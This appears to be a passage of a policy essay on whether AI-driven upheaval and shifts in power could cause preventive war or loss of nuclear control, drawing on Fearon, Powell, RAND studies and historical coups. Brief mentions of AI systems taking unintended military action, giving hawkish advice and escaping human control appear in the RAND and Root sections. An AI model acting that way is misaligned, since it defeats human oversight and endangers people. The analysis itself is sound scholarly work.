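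Jeff Colgan puts more weight on the leaders. In *Domestic Revolutionary Leaders and International Conflict* (2013), Colgan argues that revolutions bring ambitious risk-takers to power, since cautious people seldom try to overthrow a government. States with such leaders get into more international disputes. In earlier work, Colgan found that the risk of conflict was greatest when a revolutionary leader also had oil revenue, because a ruler who can pay for loyalty is more likely to stay in power after a failed war. A revolutionary government that lived on AI profits might be similarly free to risk a war.

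Many revolutions have not led to interstate war, including Portugal's in 1974 and most of those in eastern Europe in 1989. Rich countries are unlikely to have a revolution, for the reasons Fearon and Laitin give. This path to war seems more plausible in poorer countries that lose export income to AI, and a war between two of them would usually stay regional.

Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder argued in 1995 that countries moving towards democracy are more likely to fight wars than stable democracies or autocracies. In their account, old elites who suddenly have to compete for votes appeal to nationalism, while courts, parties and the press are still too weak to expose false claims. They estimated that states making the largest moves towards democracy were about twice as likely to fight a war in the next decade as states that remained autocracies.

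Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson (2009) objected that the later, more precise version of this finding, about incomplete transitions in countries with weak institutions, rested on very few cases, mainly wars over the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before 1914. Mansfield and Snyder replied that their argument also held for other cases. Fravel thinks the weakness of the diversionary explanation also casts doubt on the link between democratisation and war, since scholars have given diversion as one reason for that link.

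The dispute matters somewhat less for AI than it first appears, because writers who worry about AI's effect on politics mostly expect rulers to become less dependent on their people, which is a move away from democracy. Mansfield and Snyder's 1995 study also found more wars after moves away from democracy, but the link was weaker than for moves toward it.

### RAND's verdict on AI

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have applied some of these ideas to AI directly. Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak published *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2025. According to RAND's summary, they consider six hypotheses:

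- AI gives a state an advantage that tempts it to attack.
- A state attacks to stop a rival from gaining such an advantage.
- AI makes aggression cheaper in lives and money.
- AI causes economic and social upheaval, and leaders try to deflect the public's frustration through aggression abroad.
- An AI system takes military action that nobody intended.
- AI advisers give leaders wrong or overly hawkish advice.

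They conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons discourage attacks, and institutions and human oversight add further protection. In the introduction to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and others, Mitre and fellow editors similarly note that AGI could profoundly affect economies and institutions without necessarily leading to direct conflict between states.

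The evidence on diversionary war supports their doubts about the fourth hypothesis. Rallies in public support are usually small, the statistical results conflict, and the invasion of the Falklands now looks like a poor example. A war against another great power would also be a strange way to regain popularity, since the leader could hardly expect it to be short or victorious. A leader who wanted a diversion would more likely pick a weaker opponent, and the main danger to the great powers would be that one of them defended that opponent.

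But the fourth hypothesis is about leaders already in office, and none of the six covers upheaval that changes who holds office. The restraints RAND's researchers rely on would also offer less protection if upheaval led to war more slowly, by first bringing a new government to power. The habit of managing crises belongs to particular leaders and officials, and a new government can dismiss the officials and leave international institutions, as Germany left the League of Nations in 1933. Nuclear deterrence depends less on who governs. Hitler never faced an opponent with nuclear weapons, so an extremist government today would have much stronger reasons to avoid a great-power war than Germany had in 1939, provided that its leaders understood those reasons and did not expect their rivals to back down.

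## Shifts in power between states and preventive war

Leaders who are secure at home may still have a reason to start a war if they expect a rival to become much stronger. Scholars call such a war preventive, because the attacker fights now to avoid being in a weaker position later.

Fear of decline has contributed to wars, including the First World War, but most shifts in power have passed peacefully. Attacking another great power would make sense only if AI changed the balance of power unusually fast, or if leaders believed it was about to.

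### Why a costly war needs an explanation

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) formalizes the puzzle of why states fight instead of bargaining. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. State A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and fighting would cause each side losses worth 10. On average, A would gain 60 − 10 = 50 from a war and B would gain 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both than fighting. Greed and hostility do not explain why they fail to reach such a deal, since greedy and hostile states also benefit from avoiding these losses.

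Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational leaders might still fail to agree on a deal that avoids war. One is that they know things about their own strength that they cannot safely reveal. Before the Russo-Japanese War, Japan knew much more than Russia about the balance of forces in the region. Japan's leaders could not use this knowledge to get a better deal, because Russia would not have believed mere claims, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prepare. A government with a secret AI system for breaking into enemy networks would have the same difficulty. If it proved that the system worked, the enemy would repair the flaws that the system exploits.

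The other reason is the commitment problem. No court can hold a state that is growing stronger to its earlier promises, so its rival may prefer to fight while the rival's odds are still good. Even without fearing an invasion, the rival may expect a later peace so unfavourable that fighting now looks better. This can happen even if both governments agree about who is stronger and neither particularly wants conquest.

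### When a declining state gains by fighting

A simple version of Fearon's model shows how large the shift has to be. Each year, two states divide an income worth 1. The rising state proposes a division, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes all later income.

Let p₁ be the declining state's chance of winning this year and p₂ its chance from next year onwards. War costs it c a year. The discount factor δ is how much next year's income is worth compared with this year's, so an income of 1 every year is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total.

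If the declining state fights now, it can expect

(p₁ − c)/(1 − δ)

If it waits, the rising state will offer it only enough to prevent a war from next year onwards, which is p₂ − c a year. To keep the peace until then, the rising state can offer at most the whole of this year's income. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + δ(p₂ − c)/(1 − δ)

The declining state fights if war is worth more. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

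p₁ − δp₂ − c(1 − δ) > 1 − δ

The table uses δ = 0.9, p₁ = 0.6 and c = 0.1.

| Chance of winning from next year | Value of war now | Highest value of peace | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (no decline) | 5.00 | 5.50 | Peace |
| 55% | 5.00 | 5.05 | Peace |
| 30% | 5.00 | 2.80 | War |

With these numbers, a sudden fall of six percentage points is enough to cause a war, but a much larger fall can be peaceful if it is slow. Suppose the declining state's odds drop from 60 to 30 per cent by five points a year. The rising state can prevent war by giving the declining state 95 per cent of the income in the first year, 90 per cent in the second, and so on down to 70 per cent in the sixth. After that, 20 per cent a year is enough. The rising state can afford these payments because each year's loss is small, whereas even a full year's income could not make up for a loss of all 30 points at once.

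It also matters who sets the terms. In the example, the rising state keeps everything that the two save by not fighting. Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, lets the declining state make the offers and keep those savings. If both sides are patient and a war would destroy a share d of what they are dividing, the declining state fights when

(fall in its odds) × (1 − d) > d

If war would destroy a tenth of what is at stake, a declining state gains by attacking now only if waiting would lower its chance of winning by more than 11 percentage points. If war would destroy half, that chance would have to fall by more than 100 points, which is impossible. Sufficiently destructive weapons can therefore prevent a war that a shift in power would otherwise cause.

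Powell describes another motive for war that fits an arms race. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but find the effort too expensive. If keeping up costs 20 a year and δ is 0.9, the present value of those costs is 200, so a war that removed the threat for good at an expected cost of 150 would look cheaper. An endless race to build data centres and AI-equipped forces could create this motive even if neither side pulled ahead.

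### Rising powers and past wars

Power-transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958, holds that war is most likely when a dissatisfied rising state catches up with the leading one. Organski and Jacek Kugler (1980) found that, from 1860 to 1975, the leading powers fought each other only when one was overtaking another, and that about half of those overtakings led to war. The sample is small, and it counts several pairs of opponents from the same World War as separate cases.

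In power-transition theory the attacker is usually the rising state, whereas in Fearon's model it is the declining state. A high rate of war during power shifts could support either theory, so telling them apart requires knowing who started each war and why.

Graham Allison made the topic famous in *Destined for War* (2017), which discusses the risk of war between the United States and China. He identified 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war. Critics such as the political scientist Steve Chan have questioned how he chose and classified the cases.

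The choice of cases matters because there is no complete list of power shifts to sample from. For example, the 16 cases do not include China's economy overtaking Japan's in 2010, which happened without a war. If 20 peaceful shifts were missing, the share that ended in war would fall from three-quarters to one-third. Allison also counts Japan in 1941 as a rising power that threatened the United States, whose economy was then about five times as large. Japan's leaders attacked partly because an American oil embargo was weakening their position. Two of the four peaceful cases have occurred since 1945, so the older cases may be a poor guide to states with nuclear weapons.

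The First World War shows how hard it can be to identify the rising power. Allison treats Germany as the rising power and Britain as the ruling one. But Germany's leaders also feared decline, because Russia was building railways and enlarging its army. In the spring of 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, told the foreign secretary that Russia would complete its rearmament in two or three years and that Germany should fight before then.

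Fearon uses this case to illustrate the commitment problem. Russia could have promised not to use its future strength to threaten Austria-Hungary, Germany's main ally, in the Balkans. But nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger, so it was not worth proposing. Fearon does not think fear of Russia alone caused the war. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia. Their fear of Russia's growing strength made them more willing to risk war if Russia refused.

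The argument also has some statistical support. Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson (2015) estimated how states could expect their relative power to change, and found that larger expected shifts made war more likely. War was still rare, so most governments that expected to decline accepted the decline without going to war.

### Hidden weapons programmes

Economic growth rarely changes the balance of power within a year or two. A new weapon can, but a government has to decide to build it, and a rival that sees the work can threaten to attack before it is finished. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explored this possibility in a 2014 article, and *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, discusses their work.

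Debs and Monteiro argue that if everyone can see who is arming, the threat of attack deters states from starting, so there is no war. War becomes a risk when a state might be able to hide its programme, because it may be tempted to arm in secret and its rival may attack on suspicion. If such attacks are effective, few states try to arm, so a larger share of those suspected are innocent. They apply this argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which was partly meant to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

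The history of nuclear weapons suggests that governments are selective about preventive attacks. American officials discussed attacking the Soviet nuclear programme in the late 1940s and China's in the early 1960s, but attacked neither. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. None of those three countries could strike back as hard as the Soviet Union could have. An attack by the United States or China on the other's AI industry would be closer to the Soviet and Chinese cases.

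In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage notes that large data centres use a lot of electricity and depend on chips from a few suppliers. Rivals can therefore roughly estimate a country's computing power. They find it much harder to learn who is using the chips, what for, and whether a new algorithm has made each chip more productive. This may put AI in the dangerous middle of Debs and Monteiro's argument, where rivals can see enough to be suspicious but not enough to be reassured.

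### Would AI shift power quickly enough?

Some writers expect a sudden lead in AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) describe how a small advantage could grow if AI helped to develop better AI systems. In the extreme case, the leader would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest stress that such an advantage may well be impossible. Fearon (2025), for example, argues that nuclear weapons would still deter an AI leader.

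In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, shift the balance of power slowly, because they do so mainly by raising productivity across the whole economy, which takes decades. In his account, the country that adopts the technology most widely gains the most, even if another country invented it or has more advanced firms.

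In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding attributes this largely to American success in spreading machine tools and standard parts through many industries, with the help of large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States because it led in consumer electronics and memory chips. Japan did not, and Ding points out that Japanese industry as a whole was slower to adopt computers.

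If AI follows this pattern, the danger of preventive war is small. When a country gains only one or two points of power a year, its rival has time to catch up or negotiate. Being first to AGI would also matter less than training workers and getting ordinary firms to use the technology. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) similarly treats the competition as five races, including adoption across the economy.

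AI could spread faster than the technologies Ding studied. A factory that switched to electricity often had to rearrange its machines, whereas many firms can start using an AI system over the internet. Some military gains would not depend on AI spreading through the wider economy. An intelligence agency could use a system that finds flaws in enemy software as soon as it had access to that system. Ding's cases are therefore a better guide to economic power than to cyber warfare. The bargaining model suggests that an advantage in cyber warfare is more dangerous than an economic one, because it could come suddenly.

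In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr expects even advanced AI to improve unevenly, with gains coming years earlier in some fields than in others. Superintelligence here means AI dramatically better than people at a very wide range of tasks. Mazarr writes that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which widespread use matters as much as having the best model. Leaders who think this way have little reason to attack a rival for being a few months ahead.

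Taiwan is a possible exception, because it makes most of the world's advanced chips, so control of the island could itself change the balance of power. Powell shows that states can usually divide something that brings future power, such as territory, by making small concessions, but not if one concession causes a large jump in strength. If China gained control of Taiwan's chip factories in working order, or the United States lost access to them, the balance in AI could change too abruptly for either side to accept. AI could therefore make an old dispute harder to settle, even if nobody attacked a data centre.

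### Tariffs and export controls

Governments that fear decline can also use measures short of war. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) applies the same bargaining model to trade between the United States and China. Liu and Wen interpret the American tariffs of 2018 as a preventive trade war, meant to slow China's rise. They also argue that some trade barriers can keep the peace, because a smaller shared market is less worth fighting over. Their evidence, an account of trade relations since 1972, illustrates the theory but cannot show that fear of decline caused the tariffs.

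The United States restricts exports of AI chips to slow the shift in power. Liu and Wen cite work by Peter Schram, who shows that low-level conflict can prevent a larger war if it slows a rival's rise enough. But the target may then become the state that fears decline. The 1941 embargo on Japan was also a measure short of war. Chip controls are much milder, and China can respond by making its own chips, but a tighter blockade could give its leaders a reason to act before their position worsens.

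### Attacking to stop AGI or to keep a monopoly

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war. It concludes that the probability of war is low, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. These are judgements based on theory and history, and "low" does not correspond to a particular number.

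The bargaining model suggests why a monopoly on AGI could be more dangerous than the period before AGI exists. In that earlier period, a state that is behind would be attacking a roughly equal rival over a technology that may disappoint. A state that already has AGI knows that it works and may also be more likely to win a war, but it will lose its relative advantage if the rival catches up. Suppose it would win a war 90 per cent of the time now and 60 per cent of the time after losing its monopoly. With the other numbers unchanged, war is worth 8 and peace at most 5.5, so it attacks.

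The United States had the only comparable monopoly, on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. It had few bombs, its people had just been through a long war, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe in response. Many American officials also expected the monopoly to last longer than it did. A country leading in AI might be less restrained if it could use cyberattacks that killed nobody.

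*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses Fearon's theory to argue that there is a significant risk of an attack before one state develops superintelligence. It differs from Burdette and Demelash mainly in its view of AI. Fearon's theory describes what happens if power shifts suddenly, but not whether AI will cause such a shift or whether leaders will anticipate it.

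In the original example, suppose the declining state is unsure whether AGI will reduce its odds from 60 to 30 per cent or leave them unchanged. If its leaders think the chance of the fall is one in ten, peace is worth up to 5.23, compared with 5 for war, and they do not fight. If they think the chance is one in five, peace is worth at most 4.96, and war looks slightly better. A modest change in leaders' beliefs can therefore matter as much as a change in technology.

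Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discusses the revised version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, in his newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). He concludes that the race makes war more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. This puts people who want governments to take AI seriously in an awkward position, because warning leaders could help them prepare but could also make an attack seem more reasonable. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND advises the country in the lead not to exaggerate AGI's military potential. He adds that governments have little control over this, since companies attract investment by exaggerating it.

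### Sabotage instead of war

Unlike the war in the model, a raid on data centres would delay the rival without settling the dispute. In the original example, the declining state could expect 0.5 a year from war before the shift and 0.2 a year after it. A delay of one year is therefore worth roughly 0.3, while the costs of a war, at 0.1 a year, add up to 1. Sabotage that had low costs and stayed secret might be worthwhile when a war was not.

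Mueller lists many possible methods of interference, including cyberattacks, sabotage of power supplies, and the assassination or intimidation of researchers. The threat of retaliation does little to deter attackers who expect to remain anonymous. But attacks small enough to hide may do too little damage to be worth the risk. China's leaders might see no reason to interfere if they expected to copy American advances and use them more effectively.

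Open attacks on AI infrastructure have already happened in wartime. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States and Israel. The attacks show that commercial data centres can be hit in an ordinary air campaign, at least in countries near the attacker. They are not evidence of a preventive motive, because the war was not about AI.

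*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a deterrence policy based on such vulnerability, called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project, first by covert sabotage and if necessary by physical attack. Knowing this, no state would try. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. The paper presents MAIM partly as a description of how states would behave anyway.

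Mazarr doubts that the threat is believable, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. There is also no obvious point at which a project becomes dangerous enough to attack, and intelligence about rival projects would be unreliable. Each side might therefore grow more suspicious of the other and act on a false alarm. Mazarr adds that the comparison with the Cold War is misleading. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could survive a first strike and retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on first strikes being possible.

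The first objection is weaker against covert sabotage than against bombing. A few people inside a company could damage an important training run, and if Schram's argument applies, repeated small delays might make a larger war less likely. The objection that there is no clear threshold is harder to answer. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a threat of attack keeps the peace only if states can see who is breaking the rules, which they mostly cannot do with AI.

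### Is a fast race safer than a slow one?

Two contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about how fast AGI should be developed. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when governments do not know what their rivals have or intend to do. The longer this period lasts, the more chances governments have to misjudge each other. Kreps would therefore prefer fast development, provided that governments can observe each other's progress through published tests and estimates of computing power. AGI could later help leaders foresee how a rival would react in a crisis.

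Brundage considers speed itself the danger. Companies already cut corners to stay ahead. For example, they give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas some used to hold models back for months. The rules and hotlines that made the Cold War safer took years to develop, but a lead in AI could appear within months. A government that believed its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might attack on incomplete information.

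Their timelines also differ. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected AI to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since they wrote has been closer to Brundage's forecast.

Kreps is mainly concerned with Fearon's problem of private information. Better knowledge of a rival should help with that, but it would not solve a commitment problem. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it learned more about Hitler's aims, because it realised that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. Transparency about AI could likewise reveal that a rival was about to pull ahead.

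A fast race is less dangerous if the competitors stay level, because the reason to attack comes from a change in relative power. But governments would have to be unusually open with each other to know they were level, and a state that thinks it has a secret lead has little reason to reveal it. Without that openness, Brundage's concern seems better founded. More time would at least make any shift more gradual, as in the example where the same fall in odds, spread over six years, did not lead to war.

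### Promising restraint

If a state that will lead in AI cannot convince others that it will behave well, one response is to make its promises more believable. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They draw on theories of how states make believable commitments, and test parts of their argument with formal models.

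They identify two difficulties. First, a penalty large enough to matter today may be trivial to a country that AI has made vastly more powerful. In the bargaining example, the rising state gains 0.3 a year by pushing its rival from 0.5 to 0.2, which is worth 3 in total, so a penalty of 1 for breaking its promise would not stop it. Second, governments change. A rival may trust the current president but not the next, or may expect anyone with that much power to become more aggressive.

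A public promise is therefore weak by itself. Patell and Guest also discuss writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI models follow, limiting which tasks certain hardware can perform, and changing who may authorise military use. They call some ideas speculative, such as systems that would automatically lose capabilities. The most reliable measures would make it difficult or impossible for the leader to abuse its advantage even if its intentions later changed, but several depend on technology that does not exist yet.

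They conclude that proving restraint would be hard if everyone were certain that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, but is more feasible under realistic uncertainty. A rival may doubt that such power is possible, or expect it to be temporary, so even partial reassurance could prevent an attack. This agrees with the earlier example, in which leaders would fight if they saw a one-in-five chance that their odds would collapse, but not if they saw a one-in-ten chance.

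The leader could also share some of what makes it strong. Fearon notes that states in earlier centuries sometimes let a rival gain territory to balance their own conquests, which reduced the rival's reason to attack. The modern equivalent might be sharing access to chips or AI models. In the original example, the rising state can keep part of its advantage as long as the other side's odds do not fall below about 54 per cent next year. But a state cannot take back a model it has shared, and a recipient with poor security might let terrorists steal it.

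Other proposals from RAND rely less on trust. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the measures that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry better able to survive attack and develop defences against an enemy's AI-based weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. A country has less reason to attack the leader if it can survive being second, or if the leader's industry can recover quickly.

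Mazarr would add a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects, better intelligence about AI progress, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. However, companies in a race may refuse to pay for spare capacity and backup sites. No government has tried either strategy in full, and the case for both relies mainly on a comparison with nuclear weapons. That comparison is limited because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is harder to protect by hiding it than a missile submarine at sea.

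Shared dangers may give rivals another reason to cooperate. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) studies the race through a series of mathematical games. When the model includes risks that grow over time and threaten everyone, such as misuse or AI systems that escape human control, the players can have reason to work together to limit the technology's spread. Such an agreement would still need a way to detect cheating, and a government that suspected its rival of cheating would again have to decide whether to wait or act first.

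## How upheaval could lead to nuclear use

A government that loses control of its country may also lose control of its nuclear weapons. This is the most direct way unrest at home could lead to nuclear use.

Even a government that is secure at home may fear that a rival's AI will soon find and destroy its nuclear weapons before it can fire them. That fear could also lead to nuclear use, but it comes mainly from military technology rather than economic or political upheaval.

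### Always and never

Nuclear-armed states want their weapons to work whenever their leaders order it and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the always/never problem (Nautilus Institute, *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*). *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises* (Sokolski and Tertrais, 2013), a collection of case studies, describes why the two goals conflict. Weapons are most likely to survive an attack if they are spread out, on the move, and held by officers who can fire them without further orders, but they are safest from thieves and mutineers in a few guarded places, with the codes kept in the capital.

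Suppose, using invented numbers, that the capital has an 80 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack long enough to send the codes. If the government gives the codes to 50 commanders in advance, it can almost always retaliate. But if each commander has one chance in 1,000 of firing without orders during a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 5 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis risks unintended escalation, even if neither side has crossed a declared red line.

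Coded locks on nuclear warheads can delay a thief, but they offer little protection against a general who has seized the office that holds the codes. The United States developed these locks after a committee of Congress found in 1960 that the only protection against theft of American nuclear weapons in Europe was one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine.

### Coups, purges and a collapsing state

In April 1961 four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle from letting Algeria become independent. A French team was then preparing a nuclear test in the Sahara. One of the rebels, Maurice Challe, asked the commander of the test, General Jean Thiry, to hold on to the bomb. De Gaulle had meanwhile brought the test forward from 1 May. Thiry hesitated, but the team exploded the device on 25 April, a few hours after the coup collapsed.

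Tertrais concludes that the rebels never came close to having a usable weapon. The device needed a mechanism in the test tower to assemble it. De Gaulle seems to have wanted to show his authority more than to keep the device from the rebels. Still, the rebels might have used the device for political blackmail.

The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins dismissed the story in 2008 but later wrote a book about it. RAND's *A New Book from Brian Michael Jenkins* (2013) calls it conceivable that the generals could have ended up with the device.

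China had first tested a nuclear weapon only two years before Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution in 1966. Mark Stokes, in the same collection as Tertrais, describes how engineers at the main weapons factory split into rival factions. In October 1966 the missile force fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead over populated parts of China, which some saw as an unauthorised test. Early in 1967 a radical group led by Mao's nephew tried to occupy nuclear facilities, and a regional commander threatened to seize the test site. The government imposed martial law and sent the army to take over the factory. China later moved its central store of warheads to tunnels in a remote mountain range, under a unit separate from the missile crews.

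During the failed Soviet coup of August 1991, the plotters isolated President Mikhail Gorbachev at his holiday home. They took the portable console he would have used to authorise a nuclear launch, and he did not regain control of it for about 73 hours. According to Nikolai Sokov, the plotters put nuclear forces on higher alert for several hours. He thinks they could have ordered a launch if the early-warning system had reported an attack, but it is unclear whether they could have done so without such a report. According to another account, the chiefs of the strategic forces cut the plotters off from the command system.

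The Soviet Union broke up four months later, leaving nuclear weapons in four countries. Troops guarding some of the warheads in Ukraine swore allegiance to the new state, giving Ukraine physical control of those warheads but not the codes to arm them. Russian experts thought Ukraine could gain operational control of the weapons within nine months. Ukraine eventually gave them up, partly because keeping them would have been expensive and the United States strongly opposed it.

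On 23 and 24 June 2023 the Wagner Group, a private army that had fought for Russia in Ukraine, occupied a military headquarters in the Russian city of Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. Ukraine's military intelligence chief, Kyrylo Budanov, claimed that some of the fighters had reached a nuclear storage base near Voronezh and hoped to take small Soviet-era nuclear devices. American officials could not confirm this and said they had seen no sign that nuclear weapons were at risk. The mutiny ended within about a day. It showed that an armed group could drive a long way through a major nuclear power, but not that the group could have broken into a nuclear store or used the weapons inside.

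### How much does the record reassure?

Nobody fired a nuclear weapon at an enemy in any of these crises, and there is no confirmed theft of one. But a near miss is evidence that the danger was real and that something averted it. Reid Pauly and Scott Sagan, who assess the cases in Sokolski and Tertrais, therefore ask how close each came to disaster, whether planned safeguards or luck prevented it, and what the organisation learned.

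By that standard, the French case is less comforting than Tertrais suggests, because the outcome depended on one general who seriously considered the rebels' request. China learned more from its crisis. Stokes thinks the experience helped lead China to put the security of its warheads ahead of their readiness for use.

The Soviet government also learned from a close call. In January 1990, during unrest in Azerbaijan, a crowd blocked a runway near Baku as bombers prepared to fly nuclear weapons out. Sokov's source, an anonymous participant, said one bomber fired its cannon into the concrete to scare people away. Over the following year or so, the government withdrew such weapons from most of the outlying republics. Four countries inherited nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up, and more might have if the government had waited.

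Five crises are too few to show that the risk is low. If each had carried a 20 per cent chance of nuclear use, all five would still have ended without it about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The risk would have to have been about 45 per cent per crisis for the chance of that outcome to fall to one in 20. Such crises are also fairly common. Excluding Israel, Tertrais counts nine states that have built nuclear weapons and finds that four of them have had political crises severe enough to affect the security or control of those weapons.

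### What would AI have to do?

Job losses from automation caused none of the five crises. The causes included a colonial war, a power struggle at the top of the Chinese Communist Party and a mercenary leader's quarrel with Russia's defence ministry. Economic failure was a major cause only in the Soviet case. AI would probably endanger a state's nuclear weapons only if it first divided the people who run the state. Unemployed professionals might help cause such a division, but the evidence for this is weak.

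Economic collapse could also lead people who work with nuclear material to steal it. Russian inflation reached an estimated 2,200 per cent in 1992, and state funding nearly collapsed. Sokov describes an insider who stole weapons-grade material that year without having a buyer, a theft the authorities discovered only by accident. An AI shock would have to be far worse than current forecasts suggest to do similar damage to a large country's finances. A government short of money could reduce this danger fairly cheaply by paying its nuclear staff and guards first.

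Pakistan looks more exposed than most nuclear-armed states because it has weak public finances, active armed groups and a history of coups. Feroz Khan, in the same collection, argues that Pakistan's army chief has kept the arsenal secure through repeated changes of government. Pauly and Sagan reply that relying on one officer is dangerous if a radical takes over that post. In 1995 Pakistan arrested 40 officers over a coup plot whose leader had alleged links to Islamist groups. These dangers long predate modern AI, and upheaval caused by AI would add to them.

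### Fear of a disarming strike

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. States protect it by hiding submarines at sea and moving missile launchers around on land.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes how AI could make mobile missile launchers and submarines easier to find. Drones could watch the launchers continuously while software combined the drones' images with other intelligence. Sensors in narrow stretches of sea, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines as they passed through.

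A government that expects to lose its deterrent could disperse its weapons and let local commanders fire them. It could also plan to launch on warning, firing as soon as its sensors report an attack and before any warhead lands. Both measures make retaliation more certain but also make an accidental war more likely. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported an American attack, which the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged to be a false alarm. A government with only minutes to decide would depend heavily on that kind of judgement.

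In the extreme case, a government might strike first while its weapons still worked, for the same reason a declining state might start a preventive war. That would be a desperate choice against a rival that could retaliate.

The article also explains why AI may not weaken deterrence this much. A launcher may have moved by the time an attacking missile arrives. To track submarines reliably, a state would need a great many sensors, better batteries and better underwater communications. According to the article, states that trust their second-strike capability will probably take fewer risks with AI, while insecure ones such as North Korea or Pakistan may be more tempted to automate.

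### Fearon's case that deterrence will survive

In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a 2025 chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even superintelligent AI is unlikely to free a country from the threat of nuclear retaliation.

Nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. If Fearon is right, a country that grew enormously rich through AI still could not safely conquer a nuclear-armed rival. A rival that understood this would have less reason to start a preventive war.

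Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win such a crisis if it cares more about what is at stake.

A state would need either a reliable disarming strike or a nearly perfect defence to escape this situation. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, because nobody can rehearse the whole attack under real conditions. The table shows how hard it would be to destroy 100 launchers, assuming the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

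| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

In practice, failures are correlated. A cyberattack on the command system could disable many launchers at once, which would favour the attacker. Fearon replies that such damage would probably be temporary and that states can isolate command systems from outside networks. A single flaw in the attacker's plan could also spare many launchers.

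Fearon thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. An attacker could overwhelm a missile shield with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or avoid it by smuggling bombs into the country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such a shield could not stop.

Fearon worries more that AI will put dangerous weapons and tools of subversion in many more hands. If anyone could make a deadly and highly infectious pathogen, at least a few of the world's eight billion people would try. Individuals, small groups and states could also use AI to spread distrust, which would make it harder for governments and societies to act together. A distrusted government is also more likely to lose the loyalty of the people who guard its weapons. Fearon presents this ranking as his own expectation and does not estimate how likely either danger is.

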